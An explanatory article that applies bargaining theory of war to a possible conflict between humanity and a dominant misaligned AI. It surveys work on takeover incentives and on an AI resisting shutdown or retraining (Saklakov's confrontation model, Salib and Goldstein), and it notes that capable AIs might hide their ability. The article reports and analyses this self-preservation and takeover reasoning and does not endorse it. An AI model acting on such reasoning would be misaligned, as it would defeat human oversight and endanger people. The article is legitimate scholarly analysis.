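# Would a dominant AI have reason to fight humans? Bargaining theory when war costs the stronger side almost nothing

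## Why would rivals bargain instead of fighting?

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as territory, and each can accept a division of it or fight for the whole. Because fighting destroys part of what both want, some division should leave each of them better off than a war would. Scholars built the model to study states, but since 2024 a few writers have applied it to a possible conflict between humanity and an artificial intelligence (AI) with goals of its own. This extension is difficult because an AI might one day be so much stronger than humanity that it would lose almost nothing by fighting, and in this theory the losses from fighting are what make a deal worth having.

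### Fearon's puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the model its standard form. Wars recur even though the people who start them know beforehand that fighting destroys lives and wealth. Fearon argued that a common explanation, that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, does not solve this puzzle, because even when the winner comes out ahead, both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without fighting. The lack of a world government to stop aggressors explains why a state can attack, but not why it would choose war over a less destructive way to settle a dispute.

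In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each of them on average, because the expected winnings are $50 and the cost is $20. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 is better for both than what they could expect from fighting.

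### The model with an AI on one side

Let the total value of everything in dispute between an AI and humanity (land, energy, computing hardware and so on) be 1. War means the large-scale use of force to settle who controls these things. In the model, war is a lottery in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting, whoever wins. Three numbers, p, a and h, describe the lottery, and the rest follows from them. The right-hand column gives an example in which the two sides are nearly equal.

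| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | the AI's chance of winning a war | 0.6 |
| a | the cost of war to the AI, as a fraction of everything at stake | 0.1 |
| h | the cost of war to humans, as a fraction of everything at stake | 0.2 |
| p − a | what the AI can expect from war | 0.5 |
| (1 − p) − h | what humans can expect from war | 0.2 |
| p + h | the largest AI share that humans would accept to avoid war | 0.8 |
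| (1 − p) + a | the most humans can keep | 0.5 |

The AI wins 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and it loses a to the fighting either way, so war is worth p − a to it. War is worth (1 − p) − h to humans. These two payoffs are the disagreement point, or what each side expects if they reach no deal. Suppose a peaceful division gives the AI a share x and leaves humans 1 − x. The AI prefers it to war if x is greater than p − a. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − h, which means x is less than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer any division with x between p − a and p + h to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

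In the example, the AI can expect 0.5 from a war and humans can expect 0.2. The war would use up the remaining 0.3. Both do better than fighting if they agree to give the AI between 0.5 and 0.8, leaving humans between 0.2 and 0.5. If humans insist on more than 0.5, the AI does better by going to war.

The width of the range is (p + h) − (p − a), or a + h, which is the total cost of the war and does not depend on the odds of winning. A stronger AI can hold out for a larger share, but as long as p + h stays below 1, its added strength moves the range up without changing its width. Once p + h exceeds 1, the range ends at 1, because the AI cannot get more than everything.

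Suppose the AI in the example holds only 0.3 of the resources today. War is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain by fighting, and the common explanation predicts war. But humans can expect only 0.2 from that war, so they would rather hand over another 0.3 and keep 0.4. The AI would prefer this too, since it would hold 0.6 without fighting. So if an AI is unsatisfied and has a good chance of winning, we have reason to expect new terms, which can be harsh. Capitulation, in which the weaker side gives up what the stronger demands without a fight, counts as peace in the model, even if humans end up with little more than they would have had from losing.

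Where in the range the two sides settle depends on how they bargain. A side that can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer can push the other close to its war payoff. If the AI could do this in the example, humans would get barely more than 0.2. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, point to a more even-handed settlement in which each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning, here 0.6 for the AI and 0.4 for humans. Both must prefer this to war, since it gives them what they would win on average without the cost of fighting. It also works when neither side knows how much the other minds fighting, provided they agree on the odds.

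Because a and h are fractions of what is at stake, they depend on the value of the prize as well as on the damage. Fearon noted that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war between them would do little harm. Conversely, a very destructive war could still have a small a if victory brought the AI something far more valuable than what it lost.

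### What the model assumes, and why deals fail

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The stakes must be divisible. And neither side may prefer risk, meaning that each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. If both sides actively dislike risk, the range of deals they prefer to war is wider, and some of those deals remain even when fighting costs nothing, because a sure share is worth more to them than the gamble. Fearon thought this attitude plausible for states because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. This observation about human rulers may not carry over to an AI.

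If acceptable deals nearly always exist, something must keep the two sides from reaching one. Fearon gave three possible reasons. Each side may have private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it in the hope of better terms. They may face a commitment problem, where a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy.

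Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of these, because rivals can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, or draw lots. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the political scientist Robert Powell replied that the loser of a draw may refuse to honour it, so the problem is again one of commitment.

### Misaligned and dominant AI

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of humans, so that the two can compete for the same resources. Salib and Goldstein (2026) stress in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that such an AI need not be conscious or evil, and need not hate anyone. Competition can arise because energy, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, a tendency that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Humans want these things too, as well as control over the AI itself. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a company that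 owns an AI sharing 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the AI it has. The AI has a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its present goals after being switched off or retrained.

A dominant AI is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that would almost certainly win a war against humanity. No AI is dominant today. In the model, dominance means that p is close to 1, but a can still be high or low. A side that is sure to win may still suffer heavy losses, for instance if the losers destroy what it came for, as retreating armies have done by burning their own crops.

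Conflicting goals alone are not enough to predict war. In Fearon's model, whatever one side gains the other loses, and neither cares how the other fares, yet there is still a bargaining range, a set of deals both prefer to war. Misalignment gives the AI and humanity something to quarrel over, but whether they fight depends on the costs of war and on whether they can find a deal and trust each other to keep it.

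### How the question arose for AI

This point came up in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. Leong (2024) introduced a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, in a post of the same name. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One premise was that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of misaligned goals, so an AI capable of it would try.

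Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, replied on 16 April that the same premise would predict far more war among humans than we see. Many powerful groups have goals that differ from their neighbours' goals, but few attempt conquest. Barnett reads the social sciences as showing that the cost of war restrains these groups much more than morality does. Economists routinely model people as caring nothing for strangers, and those models rarely predict that war is the norm. Barnett cited Fearon's paper and argued that its assumptions still hold when the parties are misaligned or unequal in power. Barnett added that most people who doubt this about AI expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade and compromise even after becoming far more capable than everyone else.

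Dung was not persuaded by the comparison with human groups, and thought that a single coordinated agent with enough power and no concern for human welfare would plausibly try to take control. One of Barnett's own examples lends this some support. Barnett wrote that it is easy to pick out a set of people who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could in principle seize the rest. Barnett thought they do not do so mainly because they are not coordinated. This explanation does not apply to a dominant AI, which by definition acts as a single agent.

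Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a different doubt in the thread under Leong's post the next day. Wei Dai had the impression that "economists are still pretty confused about war". The simplest model predicts that rational rivals settle, but real rivals often fight. Researchers have added complications to explain this, but they disagree on which ones matter. Many of the complications predict war, so Wei Dai thought war might be the default "in some sense", and saw no strong reason to defer to the literature over one's own judgement. Barnett granted that human irrationality could cause a war with AIs, but considered this plausible rather than expected.

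Both had a point. As Barnett said, Fearon's argument shows that misalignment alone is not enough to cause war. But it doesn't show that war is unlikely, because it leaves open how often private information and broken promises prevent a bargain, and the evidence on that comes entirely from conflicts among humans.

The exchange partly inspired *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025), a longer treatment published in *AI and Society*. Goldstein, who also co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, applied the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and reached a conclusion closer to Wei Dai's. Goldstein argued that the usual conditions for peace could easily be missing, because the two sides would be likely to misjudge each other's strength, AIs would keep growing stronger, and humans and AIs would lack shared conventions for keeping a war limited.

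Goldstein's version of the model uses a single number, d, for the share of all resources that a war destroys. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans, so with even odds and a loss of 20%, each side can expect 40%. In terms of a and h, this means a = pd and h = (1 − p)d, so each side bears the destruction in proportion to its chance of winning. A side that is nearly certain to win therefore bears nearly all of the destruction, and it loses little from war only if the war destroys little overall.

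Goldstein sets aside AIs dramatically stronger than humans, reasoning that the costs of conflict fall as the disparity in power grows. Models of strategic conflict, Goldstein writes, do not apply to people who step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein, whose article proposes legal rights for AIs as a way to keep the peace, also leave out systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. They study "moderate-power" systems, a wide band around human level. An arbitrarily powerful AI, they write, could attack at trivial cost and risk, and they see no basis for cooperation at that limit. These two works apply Fearon's model most directly to AI, and neither covers the limit, though Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that holds back from taking everything.

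Barnett held that the model is robust to differences in power, while Goldstein held that it stops applying when the difference is extreme. Barnett is right about p, the AI's odds of winning, because a range of deals remains at any p as long as fighting costs the AI something. Goldstein is concerned with a, the AI's cost of fighting, and what is left to bargain over when a is close to zero.

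## What happens to a peaceful deal as the AI's cost of fighting falls to zero?

The cost of fighting can be low for the AI alone or for both sides, and a low cost doesn't guarantee that the AI would win. The table separates these cases, starting from the earlier example. The last two columns show the smallest share humans would accept to avoid war and the largest share the AI would leave them, which are the two ends of the bargaining range.

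| Case | p | a | h | Least humans would accept | Most humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costs both sides something | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| War is free for both | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| War is free for the AI only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The AI is nearly sure to win, at little cost | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| The same, more extreme | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.002 |
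| The AI is certain to win, at no cost | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If war costs neither side anything, the range of acceptable deals shrinks to a single point. Fighting would give the AI an expected 0.6 of what is at stake and humans 0.4, so only a 60/40 split satisfies both. Even then, neither gains by keeping the peace, and the slightest error in setting the shares gives one of them a reason to fight. But this case requires that humans lose nothing by fighting, which is hard to imagine in a war with a dominant AI.

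If only the AI's cost falls to zero, the range of acceptable deals is still 0.2 wide. The AI insists on at least 0.6, and humans would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid war. Only humans now save anything by avoiding war, so the AI gains from a deal only if they share some of that saving. The AI is indifferent between war and an offer of exactly 0.6, so humans have to offer slightly more, such as 0.61, for it to prefer peace.

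High odds of an AI victory weaken the human position much more. With p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, humans can keep at most 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. Half of this comes from the 1% chance that the AI would lose, and half from the harm it would suffer even if it won. War is worth 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19 to humans. The value is negative because their losses, which can include lives, outweigh their slim chance of victory. In the model, they would give up everything rather than fight.

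A low cost of fighting therefore does not cause war by itself. If both sides know the odds and the costs, and can trust each other to keep an agreement, a dominant AI can get nearly everything by demanding it. Humans give in, on terms that get worse for them as p rises and a falls. The 2% is the most they could keep, and an AI that can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer could leave them less.

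If the AI is certain to win and fighting costs it nothing, it gets everything whether it fights or accepts a surrender. It is therefore indifferent, and the model doesn't predict which it will choose. Anything the model leaves out could then decide the matter. A trivial cost of fighting would make the AI prefer accepting a surrender, while a trivial cost of arranging and policing the surrender would make it prefer to fight. These omitted costs can also be decisive when fighting isn't free. In the 2% example, if negotiating and supervising a settlement cost the AI more than 2% of the stakes, it would do better to attack than to accept even a total surrender.

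### Stepping on ant-hills

The algebra supports only part of Goldstein's remark about ant-hills. The formula for the most the weaker side can keep holds for any values of p and a. For ants, p is about 1 and a is about 0, so they can keep almost nothing that people want. This is roughly what happens when a builder clears a site. Ants remain plentiful without any bargaining because people have no use for most of the ground where ants live.

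Ants also differ from humans in that they cannot capitulate, which has little to do with the cost of conflict. A builder cannot tell a colony to leave, so he has to use force, even though a colony that moved on request would save him some work. Humans can understand a demand and comply with it, so a dominant AI that wanted something from them could try asking first. In the model, it would do so whenever asking costs it less than fighting.

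The comparison fits better if the AI is not something that bargains. A commenter on Goldstein's forum post introducing the paper pictured an AI catastrophe as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The commenter also thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans was only a small part of the ants' survival problem. Another commenter disputed that human-level ability is a wide band in the middle of the scale. If the band is narrow, AI could soon pass through the region where Goldstein's analysis applies, and the limiting case would matter most.

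Goldstein also wrote that much stronger systems would "obliterate the interest" of strategic models, which is easier to defend than the claim that the models do not apply. At p = 0.999 and a = 0.001, both sides still prefer some deals to war, but those deals differ only in how they divide the last 0.2% between humans and the AI. Whether humans can live on 0.2% then becomes more important to them.

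### When the remainder is too small to live on

So far, the model has assumed that humans can accept any share, however small. But real people need a minimum of food, water, energy and space. The survival floor, s, is the smallest share that would keep everyone alive. If s is below (1 − p) + a, some deals keep everyone alive and still suit the AI better than war, but if s is above that level, no deal does both.

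Take the 2% example again, and suppose that humans need 5% to survive. The AI expects 98% from fighting, so it will reject any deal that leaves them that much. Resisting gives humans a 1% chance of winning, and they will die if they surrender. The cost of war, which made them give way before, no longer deters them because they have nothing left to lose. They fight even though both sides agree on the odds and would keep their promises.

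So the rule that the weaker side capitulates when the stronger side would lose little by fighting has an exception, because Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers risk no longer holds. People who would starve on a guaranteed 2% share would rather take a 1% chance of getting everything, which makes them risk-seeking in the model's sense, however cautious they are by temperament.

A lottery could in theory restore the bargain. Suppose the two sides drew lots, with humans having just under a 40% chance of keeping 5%. The AI would give up slightly less than 2% on average and would prefer this to war. Humans would prefer it too, since their chance of survival would be almost 40% instead of 1%. But if humans lost the draw, they would have to accept death without resisting, and it's hard to see why they would. This is the most extreme form of Powell's objection to settling disputes by lot.

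A deal could also keep fewer people alive. If everyone together needs 5% of the resources, and needs are proportional to numbers, 2% would support two people in five. The species could therefore survive on a far smaller share of the resources than everyone now living would need. The other three in five would still have every reason to fight, so humanity would no longer have a common interest in accepting the terms.

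The floor is hard to estimate. Bangladesh, the most densely populated of the large countries, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. If everyone lived at that density, they would occupy a little over 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland. Farming now takes up about a third of all land. More productive farming could reduce this a great deal, though probably not quickly. If the dispute were over land, a ceiling of 2% would be too low for the present population, even without counting the land needed to grow food.

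Barnett was more relaxed about small shares in the thread under Leong's post. Barnett considered it acceptable for humans to receive less than 1% of world income if they had a high standard of living and were treated well, and thought this was more or less the default outcome. Dung replied that the paper's notion of disempowerment was closer to perpetual oppression or extinction. The 1% and the 4% measure different things. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, 1% of income would equal all the world's income now. That growth would help humans buy anything AI makes cheaper, but it would help less with land, whose quantity is fixed.

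The floor also depends on what is at stake. If the AI and humanity are dividing the resources of the whole solar system, s is tiny because everything humans need on Earth is a minute fraction of the total. But a given amount of war damage is also a smaller fraction of the total, so a falls by the same factor. A larger prize therefore doesn't change the ratio of what humans need to the damage they can do.

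Even a small chance of defeat can matter to the AI if it stands to lose a large enough prize. If the prize is worth a million Earths to the AI, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all is an expected loss of one Earth. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally would give up a good deal of Earth to avoid that risk. This helps humans only if they have some real chance of winning and if leaving them alive doesn't put the prize at risk in some other way.

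### A peace that is worse than no AI at all

Humans could survive under a peace deal and still be worse off than they were before AI. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asked when a bargain would leave them at least as well off. The paper examines whether mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, could last between humans and AI without the AI having to care about humans.

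This standard differs from the disagreement point. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if the gang had burned down the shop, but worse off than before the gang arrived. Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only an outcome better than a fight. Both sides can therefore willingly accept a peaceful agreement that wastes nothing, even though one of them would have preferred never to have met the other.

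In Mohseni's model, humans get a share y of one unit of resources. Their payoff is 1 − e^(−my), where m is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises with y, but each equal increase in y adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans have all the resources and m is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises m, so humans can reach that baseline with a share of only 1/m. They need 10% of the resources if productivity rises tenfold and 0.1% if it rises a thousandfold.

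The AI gets the rest, 1 − y, and turns each unit into k units of whatever it aims to produce, where k is its capability. It produces at this full rate only if humans receive enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that amount. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 for an AI that can do nothing without humans to 1 for an AI that does not need them at all. The AI's overall payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff. The weight on the human payoff, w, measures how much the AI cares about humans.

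If bargaining fails, humans can lose a fraction of their pre-AI payoff, and the AI can lose a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The failure could be a war, or the AI could outbid humans for land, energy and materials. In a war with a fully independent AI, γ equals (1 − p) + a, the AI's chance of losing plus the damage it suffers whether it wins or loses.

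The terms then follow from a standard formula, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. It gives the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power here includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer, and is separate from the chance of winning a war.

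Suppose that the AI does not care about humans at all, so that w is zero. It will agree to terms that leave humans above their pre-AI baseline only if

1/m < (1 − θ) + γ.

The left side is the share that humans need. The right side is their leverage, which consists of what the AI would lose without their contribution and what they could make it lose in a conflict. The first part gives an AI that still needs humans a reason to share with them. For a fully independent AI, the first part is zero, and the condition becomes 1/m < γ.

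If γ is 0.05, the AI can be sure of 95% of its maximum output when bargaining fails. It therefore refuses any deal that gives it less than 95% of the resources, so humans keep at most 5%. If they need 10% to live as well as they did before AI, every deal the AI would accept leaves them worse off, even if there is no fighting and they all survive. This condition has the same form as the one for the survival floor, with 1/m in place of s.

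| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share needed to match life before AI | Enough if p = 0.99 and a = 0.01 (humans keep up to 2%)? | Enough if p = 0.999 and a = 0.001 (up to 0.2%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | No | No |
| 10 times | 10% | No | No |
| 100 times | 1% | Yes | No |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

Technology reduces the share that humans need, but the growth of AI reduces the share that they can keep, so the outcome depends on which falls faster. Mohseni measures the AI's cost of conflict against its total potential output, so a fixed amount of damage counts for less as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose that humans could at first do damage equal to 20% of the AI's output. If the AI became a hundred times as capable, the same damage would equal only 0.2%. Humans would then stay above the baseline only if their own productivity had risen more than five-hundredfold.

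The damage humans can do might, however, grow with the AI's economy. If humans could always destroy a tenth of the AI's power stations and data centres, the AI would lose about a tenth of its output at any level of capability. Goldstein's version of the war model works this way because it fixes the share of resources that war destroys. The AI's cost of fighting, as a share of its output, therefore depends largely on whether the destructive power of human weapons grows as fast as the AI's economy, which the model does not predict.

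Even when the condition holds, humans may not get the better terms. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, the AI gives humans only the larger of what they would have if bargaining failed and what is needed to keep them working. Both can be below the pre-AI baseline, even if the AI depends completely on human labour. In a worked example, Mohseni let the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. A deal good enough for humans remained possible until the AI was two-thirds independent, but the deal the two sides would actually reach fell below the baseline when the AI was only about a third independent.

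Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. When the AI did not care about humans, an arrangement that would leave both sides better off than without each other existed in 62% of the combinations, but bargaining led to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose and are not forecasts, but they show how often bargaining can lead to a deal that favours the AI even when one that benefits both sides exists.

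### How much would the AI have to care?

Once humans have no leverage, only the AI's care can keep them above the baseline. Suppose that the AI is fully independent, that conflict costs it nothing and that it can dictate the terms. It compares what an extra unit of resources would add to its payoff in its own hands and in human hands. Keeping the unit is worth (1 − w)k. Giving it away is worth w times the extra human payoff, which at the share 1/m comes to w × m/e. The AI goes on giving until humans have passed their baseline only if

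w > k / (k + m/e).

With k = 100 and m = 10, the weight w must be above 0.96. If k rises to 1,000 with m still at 10, w must be above 0.996. As capability grows, the required weight approaches 1, which would be perfect alignment. It does so whatever units the model uses to measure the two payoffs, but the exact figures depend on those units, so a weight of 0.96 has no meaning outside the model.

This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what the same unit would do for humans at their baseline. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, the required care stops rising at some level below 1. In the 294 parameter combinations with an independent AI, strong AI bargaining power and high human costs of conflict, the median required care was 0.98 when the value of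 the goal grew with capability and 0.51 when it did not.

Barnett argues that humans who want only consumption take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this but adds that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI with a limited goal still loses something if humans change that goal, so it must care about them somewhat to let them keep this power. The more likely humans are to use the power, the more the AI must care.

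The analysis so far treats the AI as a single party, but Mohseni also considers a population of AIs in which some leave humans a share and others keep everything. If AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the generous ones survive only if the selfish ones lose at least as much to sanctions as the generous ones give up. If the generous AIs give up 10%, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take 30% of what they hold, the average penalty is 15%, which is enough. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads, and the selfish AIs take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

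Humanity is made up of groups with different bargaining power. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, so the leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one computed example, an elite of 5% of the population controls such an input and stays above its baseline until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The rest of the population has a weaker bargaining position and more to lose. When the AI is only half independent, they already need it to have a care weight of 0.81 to stay above their baseline. An average for humanity could hide that most people are worse off.

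Commitment problems and private information can upset a peaceful deal even before the AI's cost of fighting reaches zero. Because the AI cannot bind its stronger future self, humans who foresee worse terms may halt AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing. And if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their ability, whether or not they are aligned.

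### What the result takes for granted

Mohseni assumes that growing capability makes the AI more independent, gives it more bargaining power, lowers its cost of conflict and raises the cost to humans. These assumptions are plausible but not certain. For instance, new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, and the AI might then continue to depend on them. The formulas would still apply in that case, but humans would keep their leverage.

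Mitochondria and domesticated animals seem to be counterexamples. Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, descend from bacteria and have lived inside much larger partners for a very long time, and domesticated animals do well beside humans. Mohseni replies that weaker partners last either because the stronger one still needs them or because it controls their reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Some horses remain because people like them, which counts as care in the model.

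Growth is a more serious objection. If AI makes the economy enormous, humans could live well on a small share of it. Mohseni agrees that this makes humans easier to satisfy, but denies that it gives an uncaring, independent AI any reason to satisfy them when its cost of fighting is zero. That is correct at exactly γ = 0. When γ is above zero, growth helps by lowering 1/m, and it also lowers how much the AI must care about humans. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, so that m equals k, the required weight of care stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. This may not continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point.

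The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live on income from property, like pensioners, if humans and AIs accept the same laws. Mohseni answers that laws can protect the weaker side as long as breaking them costs the stronger side enough to deter it. In the model, that penalty is part of γ. Once humans have no leverage, someone or something else must enforce the laws. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about humans. If it is a constraint built into the dominant AI, it is a form of alignment. This argument is strongest when a single AI dominates. Where there are many AIs, some might defend property rights to protect themselves, and humans could benefit even if no AI cared about them.

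An AI that has no need of humans might also leave them alone. Mohseni concedes that if it can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, humans keep their baseline when bargaining fails. Mutualism would end, since neither side would be doing anything for the other, but humans would be no worse off than before AI. They are worse off only if the AI wants what they hold. The formulas for the largest share humans can keep assume that it does, and that it values each unit of the last 2% as much as each unit of the 98% it already has.

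## What would a dominant AI gain by fighting?

If a dominant AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, it has one less reason to keep the peace, but it still needs a motive to fight. An AI that already had everything it wanted would gain nothing from a war, even if it lost nothing by fighting. A dominant AI has a motive only if it loses something by leaving humans alone.

It could lose in three ways. Humans hold land, energy and materials that the AI could use for its own goals. They might switch it off, or build a rival AI strong enough to challenge it. And while they remain free to try, the AI has to keep watching them, which uses up resources in every period. These losses add up to the cost of peace. If we count it as a fraction of everything at stake, peace is worth 1 minus this cost to the AI. War is worth p − a, so the AI does better by fighting when

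cost of peace > (1 − p) + a.

The right-hand side is the most humans can keep. This limit now has to cover the resources humans hold, the danger they pose, and the resources the AI uses to watch them. At p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, the AI would accept a total loss of up to 2% from all three.

Humans can hand over resources, so an AI that wants only resources has reason to demand them before it attacks. Humans would usually agree, unless the terms left them too little to live on. They can't so easily give up their ability to cause trouble later. A population that has handed over its weapons and power stations still includes people who know how to build another AI. A dominant AI could therefore have a reason to attack people who had already surrendered.

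### Does weakness make humans safe?

Barnett, who had argued that misalignment alone does not lead to war, later outlined a further argument on an online forum. Barnett's main claim was that no single AI could take over the world, because others would compete with it. But Barnett also asked whether an AI that could take over would want to. It could instead get rich within a system of trade, compromise and law, and war is wasteful and risky by comparison, even against weak opponents. Barnett wrote that the weakness of humans "cuts both ways". An AI could defeat them easily, but it would gain little because they would be no threat to its power. In another discussion, Barnett compared the opposite view to claiming that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has a reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens Bezos's power.

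The comparison works partly because a minimum-wage worker owns very little, and partly because theft could put Bezos in prison. A poor family living on top of a copper deposit is too weak to be a threat, but it has something a mining company wants. Humanity is more like the family than the worker, because it now controls the whole surface of the Earth.

A commenter under Barnett's outline replied that the waste of war matters only relative to what the winner gains. Some AIs might be able to build Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of solar collectors around a star. For them, the losses from a war on Earth could be negligible. Even 50 years of rebuilding might not matter to such an AI.

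Whether the delay matters depends on how patient the AI is. If it values each year 1% less than the year before, a 50-year delay reduces the value of its future by almost 40%. At 0.01% a year, the reduction is about 0.5%. So the reply holds for a very patient AI, but not for one that discounts the future at rates common in human business.

A large prize is also a reason to fight only if the AI has to win the war to get it. If it could build collectors around the Sun while humans stayed on Earth, it would have nearly all of the prize without fighting. Victory would add only the Earth, which is also negligible on this scale.

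The commenter also replied that humans are an indirect threat as long as they can create new AIs with different goals. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He writes that humanity might stand no chance against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, but another one built by humans could be a serious problem for the first.

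This reply is stronger because it does not depend on humans owning much. A 0.1% chance that humans will build a rival that takes everything is as large an expected loss for the AI as giving up 0.1% of everything. But the AI might be able to prevent this without killing anyone, because training a powerful AI takes large data centres and specialised chips, which a dominant AI could demand or destroy. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt, because they would try to evade it. A commenter on Soares's post wanted the argument in numbers, starting with how many more resources the AI would get by killing people. The commenter put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

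### The risk of shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a formal model of the shutdown motive. The AI earns one unit of reward in each time step while it is running. It discounts future reward by a factor δ per step, so a unit two steps away is worth δ² now. While the AI cooperates, humans may switch it off permanently in any step, with probability q. It can instead confront them, which takes up the current step and has a one-off cost C, but permanently ends the risk of shutdown.

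Cooperation is then worth

1 + δ(1 − q) + δ²(1 − q)² + … = 1 / (1 − δ(1 − q)),

and confrontation is worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … − C = δ / (1 − δ) − C.

In Saklakov's example, δ is 0.99 and q is 1%. Cooperation is worth 50.25 steps of reward and confrontation is worth 99 − C, so the AI gains by fighting if C is below 48.75. That threshold is almost half of the 100 steps its future would be worth with no risk of shutdown. The table keeps δ at 0.99 and varies q.

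| Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating, in steps of reward | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | about 0 |
| 0 | 100 | never pays |

If q is zero, the AI does slightly worse by fighting than by cooperating, even if the war is free. Cooperation is worth 100 steps of reward and a free war is worth 99, because the AI gives up one step to fight and gets nothing in return. The loss is one step no matter how patient the AI is.

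Saklakov nevertheless concludes that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to confront humans, because a patient AI would accept large losses to end even a small risk of shutdown. Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues' theorem that most goals favour avoiding shutdown in a wide class of decision problems. But an AI could also avoid shutdown by making itself useful, persuading people to leave it running, or negotiating, and the model includes only confrontation.

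Saklakov also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose the AI wins with probability p and gets no further reward if it is defeated, and that C is subtracted either way. War is then worth 99p − C. With a 1% shutdown risk and p = 0.6, war is worthwhile only if C is below about 9, and at p = 0.5 it is a mistake even if C is zero. For a dominant AI with p = 0.99, the threshold for C is 47.8, only slightly below the 48.75 that applies when victory is certain. But if the shutdown risk is 0.01%, a 1% chance of defeat makes war a bad choice even when C is zero.

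An AI that is certain to win also would not normally face a 1% chance of being switched off by humans in every step. Both could be true if the AI would win only by moving first. But an AI with copies running in many places that humans couldn't switch off would have a shutdown risk close to zero. In the model, it would then have almost no reason to fight, so the motive is strongest for an AI that humans could still stop.

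Humans who expect to lose a war would want to lower q, the risk that they switch the AI off, and so would the AI. Suppose the AI would lose 10 steps of reward by going to war. It would fight if the risk were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%, because removing the smaller risk would gain it only 8 steps. Humans could therefore avoid war by giving up most of their power to switch the AI off. They would lose their best means of correcting a mistake, and the AI would have to trust them not to take the power back, but both sides might prefer this to war.

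In a second part of the paper, Saklakov lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would not lose by fighting, Saklakov argues, humans will expect an attack and shut it down first, so peace cannot last. But the calculation keeps q the same whichever choice humans make. If they trusted the AI and left it running, q would be zero, and the AI would lose by fighting, so trust could sustain itself. Distrust could also sustain itself, because an AI that expects humans to shut it down has a reason to attack, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to shut it down.

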